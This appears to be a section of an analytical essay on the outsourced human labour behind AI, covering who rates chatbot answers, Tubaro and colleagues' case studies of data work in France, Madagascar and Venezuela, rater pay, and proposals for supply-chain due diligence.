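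Most of what is known about raters comes from developers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how companies build language models, summarises Anthropic's 2022 description of the workers who produced its preference data. Anthropic hired experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and later others from Upwork. All were in the United States, 68% were White, and there were almost as many women as men. More than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

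These raters were highly educated, like DiPLab's respondents, but lived in a much richer country. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, which included Filipino and Bangladeshi members, differed from both groups. Pay and gender figures from Microworkers therefore can't substitute for figures on people who rate chatbot answers.

Research papers are another possible source, because academics also hire people to label text. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) checked whether papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 reported annotators' pay, age, gender, education, nationality and country of residence. It counted missing details only as unreported, since the researchers may have collected them without publishing them. Such an audit can measure how open the field is about its workers, but it can't show who the undescribed workers were.

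## What the case studies show about who organises the work, and what Tubaro proposes

The surveys describe individual workers but contain little about the companies between them and AI developers. Tubaro and colleagues study those companies in *Where does AI come from?*, which compares France, Madagascar and Venezuela. Their fieldwork took place in France in 2018 and 2019 and in the other two countries between 2020 and 2022, so the cases show how companies organised data work before ChatGPT. Language already influenced where the work went, as the researchers had expected. They found French companies hiring in Madagascar, a former French colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French.

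### From the marketplace to the managed team

Venezuela is the case closest to a pure marketplace. Data workers there took tasks from home on international platforms and had almost no contact with the clients. Some solved captchas for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds per captcha, the pay would be between 18 and 54 cents an hour. Others sold sets of selfies for face recognition at $3 to $5 a set, and worried about what else might happen to the pictures.

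A marketplace can also easily shut workers out. At the time of the interviews, one platform gave Venezuelans access to only 10% of the tasks in its international projects. It wanted a more varied workforce and considered Venezuelan work unsatisfactory. Tubaro and colleagues blame power cuts, slow internet and old computers for any problems with quality. Some workers wrote scripts to get round the quota.

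Madagascar is at the opposite end, where firm-like platforms manage supervised teams. Small companies there bring people into offices in the capital, Antananarivo, to work for mostly French clients. The country already had call centres, and data work became another service to sell. The researchers interviewed 215 people, 180 of them workers, and observed four companies. The workers had employment contracts, equipment and colleagues to learn from, but the contracts were often short, late payment was common and wages did not keep up with inflation.

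Several arrangements coexisted in France. The local platform on which the researchers recruited most participants began as a French version of Amazon Mechanical Turk, then moved towards managing projects for its clients. One French worker, recruited through a different arrangement, checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client, an American company, used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and hired a Spanish subcontractor to recruit workers. A contractor in Italy handled the daily management.

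Tubaro and colleagues call such chains "deep labour" because the layers of intermediaries reminded them of the layers of a neural network in deep learning. These intermediaries train and monitor workers without strictly employing them, so deep labour falls between the marketplace and the firm.

### Why companies choose one or the other

A marketplace would suit a company that wants 10,000 people to record the same sentence, because it needs many different voices quickly, one bad recording does little harm, and the speakers learn nothing secret. If the company instead wants people to check how its assistant handled customers' private requests, those people have to learn detailed rules and may see confidential material, so the company has good reason to pay a contractor to train and supervise a stable team.

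Tubaro and colleagues found that AI preparation occurs in every arrangement but is especially common on marketplaces, while verification and impersonation tend to go to firms or deep-labour chains.

Madagascar only partly fits this. As expected, the researchers saw verification only in formal companies, but they found impersonation in informal businesses too. In some of these, a worker with a good reputation on a platform handed out tasks to relatives in a living room. Such a business can hardly offer the secure contracts that supposedly keep workers discreet. One preparation task in Madagascar, updating maps for military use, required access to sensitive data. So the need for secrecy seems to be a better predictor of who organises the work than the three functions are.

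The researchers acknowledge that case studies are not well suited to testing causes. They also can't tell whether companies will keep using the whole range of arrangements or settle on one.

### The cameras in French shops

The most striking example of impersonation is the "smart" shop cameras that were supposed to alert security guards to shoplifters automatically. In fact, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched the footage. Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli had already described the case in a 2023 article that Tubaro did not co-author.

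A seller would want a managed team for this because a worker could reveal that the product did not work as advertised, and because the footage showed real shoppers. Tubaro and colleagues point out that the secrecy also hurts the workers, because people who believe that software does the job will not recognise the value of the human work.

The researchers heard of something similar in Egypt, where a company owner told them that workers in a Cairo suburb checked the feeds of Chinese face recognition cameras. The researchers could not find out whether the cameras' users thought the system was automatic, so the work may have been ordinary verification.

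### Outsiders with and without contracts

Tubaro and colleagues think outsourcing is the main cause of platform workers' poor conditions, and that campaigns overlook this when they aim, as they often do, to get workers recognised as employees. An AI developer employs its engineers directly but buys data work from outside. It can impose strict standards on data workers, but they have no claim on its profits, and competition among suppliers keeps their pay down. A Malagasy worker has a contract with a small local firm that has little money, and a Venezuelan worker has no employment contract, but neither gets a share of the developer's wealth.

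The comparison is good evidence that an employment contract does not guarantee decent conditions. It is weaker evidence that outsourcing causes poor conditions, because none of the cases includes data workers employed directly by an AI developer. Pay in the Malagasy firms was also similar to pay in other local outsourcing jobs, so the low pay may largely reflect low wages across Madagascar.

### Who organises preference rating

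Tubaro and colleagues do not discuss preference rating, and their reasoning could support using either a marketplace or a managed team for it. Rating produces training data in bulk, which suggests a marketplace. But raters may see unreleased models and must apply long instructions consistently, which suggests a managed team. If secrecy and quality matter more than the function the work serves, most rating should go to managed teams.

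Some recent evidence for this comes from the AFP journalist Daxia Rojas, who reported in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* in October 2025 that the subcontractor GlobalLogic was helping to train Google's Gemini model. Google describes GlobalLogic as the workers' employer, which puts GlobalLogic at the firm end of the range. Outlier and Surge AI, a data company that works with Anthropic, are harder to place from the news report.

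The managed work at GlobalLogic was insecure. In September 2025, the company fired almost 250 people in the United States who worked on Gemini, after several of them complained about unequal pay and asked for better conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, had joined a union to campaign for sick leave, paid time off and affordable health care. GlobalLogic declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for the conditions. Tubaro and colleagues describe this separation between developer and worker, which here affected employees in a rich country.

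### Specialists at $50 an hour

Rojas also found Outlier offering $30 to $50 an hour to experts in biology, the Malay language or programming in Spanish. The top rate is about 40 times the $1.22 that DiPLab's Egyptian respondents averaged. Anthropic said it requires that data labellers be paid at least $16 an hour, about 13 times the Egyptian average.

Pay can be far lower within the same group of companies. Scale AI owns both Outlier and Remotasks, and according to Rojas, Remotasks pays about one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI says its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts can be true only if the one-cent tasks are exceptions or workers receive some other payment for them.

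Expert pay contradicts one expectation in *Where does AI come from?*. Tubaro and colleagues expected all data workers to have low pay and poor conditions because they are all outsiders to the AI companies. Outlier's specialists are outsiders too, yet their advertised rates are high. This is probably because far fewer people can find the mistake in a chatbot's chemistry than can draw a box around a car in a photograph, and specialists often have other well-paid work available.

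However, a high hourly rate does not guarantee a high income. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year at $50 an hour would earn $100,000, but a freelancer may get far fewer hours. The rates come from job listings and don't show what people earned after unpaid time. Workers suing Scale AI in the United States accuse it of withholding pay, wrongly treating them as contractors and exposing them to traumatic material. Some say they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Scale AI would not comment on the cases, but said it warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop at any time.

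The market is divided by pay, but even well-paid specialists may lack security. Nobody has published how many raters are in each group. If there are few specialists, most raters are still poorly paid, although some of the people whose judgements most directly shape the latest chatbots are paid well.

### The dual footprint

In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro considers the minerals in AI hardware alongside the data work. The "dual footprint" is the total impact of producing and using AI on the natural and social surroundings that supply its resources. The idea of a footprint comes from ecology, where researchers in the 1990s began to express everything a population consumes in a single unit, such as an area of land. Others later calculated a "bad labour" footprint, which traces problems such as child labour and damage to workers' health to the countries whose consumption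 leads to them.

Tubaro is still interested in where the burdens fall but does not measure a footprint, because official statistics do not define AI and data work clearly enough. Instead, the article describes two cases.

In the first case study, Argentina supplies the United States with data work and with lithium for batteries. The country gains dollars and new mining infrastructure, but it depletes a natural resource and had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022. Many of its data workers have a main job that gives them benefits and legal protection. Tubaro argues that the platforms free-ride on the local employers who provide these jobs, because workers can accept such poorly paid and unprotected tasks only while somebody else provides their security.

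The second case is Madagascar, which exports nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, and data work to France. Mining accounted for almost a third of exports in 2021 but only about 1% of government revenue. Malagasy data workers usually have no other job, and many of the younger ones live with their parents. Tubaro concludes that families are covering part of the cost of this labour.

The claim of a subsidy is more convincing for Madagascar than for Argentina. A parent who houses a full-time worker is paying for something that wages would normally cover. An Argentine employer provides the same benefits whether or not an employee labels images in the evening, so it loses nothing unless the employee turns up tired. Even for Madagascar, the article does not show whether other young workers in Antananarivo live with their parents just as often.

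The minerals are even less directly linked to AI. Phones and electric cars also use lithium, nickel and cobalt, and Tubaro does not estimate how much of the trade is due to AI. The article cites a calculation by Adrien Berthelot and colleagues for one generative AI service. Running it for a year required minerals and metals equivalent to making 5,659 smartphones, almost entirely because of users' own devices and web servers. This suggests a full count would have to include a lot of equipment that people also use for other things.

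In a seminar abstract in *Intervenants séance 2/6*, Tubaro says these supply chains prolong the economic dependencies of the colonial era. That fits Madagascar and France well, but Argentina less so, because its data workers mainly serve clients in the United States rather than Spain.

### Duties for the companies at the top

Malagasy data workers already have employment contracts, so Tubaro and colleagues argue that reclassifying platform workers as employees would not be enough. They propose combining labour law, technology regulation and economic development policy, preferably agreed between countries. The most concrete part is due diligence, a legal duty on the lead company to ensure that its whole supply chain, including in other countries, respects labour law and human rights. France and Germany already have such laws, designed for large multinationals, and the researchers suggest adapting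 them to cover smaller AI start-ups.

Tubaro also wants researchers who develop or use AI to disclose the data work behind it, much as some already report carbon emissions. They would give at least the number and location of the workers, their instructions and their pay, in words if they had no exact figures. This would take little effort and help answer questions that the surveys leave open, such as how many people rate chatbot answers and what they earn. But companies have commercial reasons to keep this information private, and many make their workers sign non-disclosure agreements, so voluntary reporting would probably miss the worst cases.

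Tubaro has made the same case in public, in more general terms. According to CREST's undated summary, *Paola Tubaro Sheds Light on the Invisible Workforce Behind AI*, Tubaro spoke at the Night of Ideas at the Teatro Colón in Buenos Aires about the low wages and lack of rights of people who label data and moderate content. In a follow-up interview with the Argentine newspaper Clarín, Tubaro called for greater transparency, fairer conditions and ethical recognition of the workers' contribution.

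The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to online work, but only when the worker is in the EU, so it does not protect workers in Antananarivo. Leila Chaibi, a French member of the European Parliament who helped pass the directive, told Rojas that neither it nor the EU's AI regulation mentions click workers.

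Chaibi thought the EU's separate due diligence directive could help them, but said member states were questioning it. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to restrict it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to delay its duties until 2029. A French start-up that buys data work in Madagascar would therefore be exempt, which is the opposite of what Tubaro and colleagues recommended.

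The most serious objection to due diligence is that it could harm the people it is meant to protect. A company liable for conditions in a poor country may find it easier to stop buying there than to improve them. The Venezuelan quota illustrates the risk, since the platform responded to doubts about quality by cutting workers' access to tasks rather than helping them with equipment. A high minimum rate could have a similar effect. If a developer had to pay $16 an hour everywhere, it would have much less reason to hire in Cairo, where many people would be glad to work for half that.

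A law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to try to fix a problem before they leave, and by tying minimum pay to local living costs. Enforcement would still be difficult. Google says it has a code of conduct and regular audits for its subcontractors, but these did not prevent the dispute at GlobalLogic. However, AI companies enforce detailed standards for the data they buy, even through several layers of contractors, so they should be able to find out whether the people producing it get paid.
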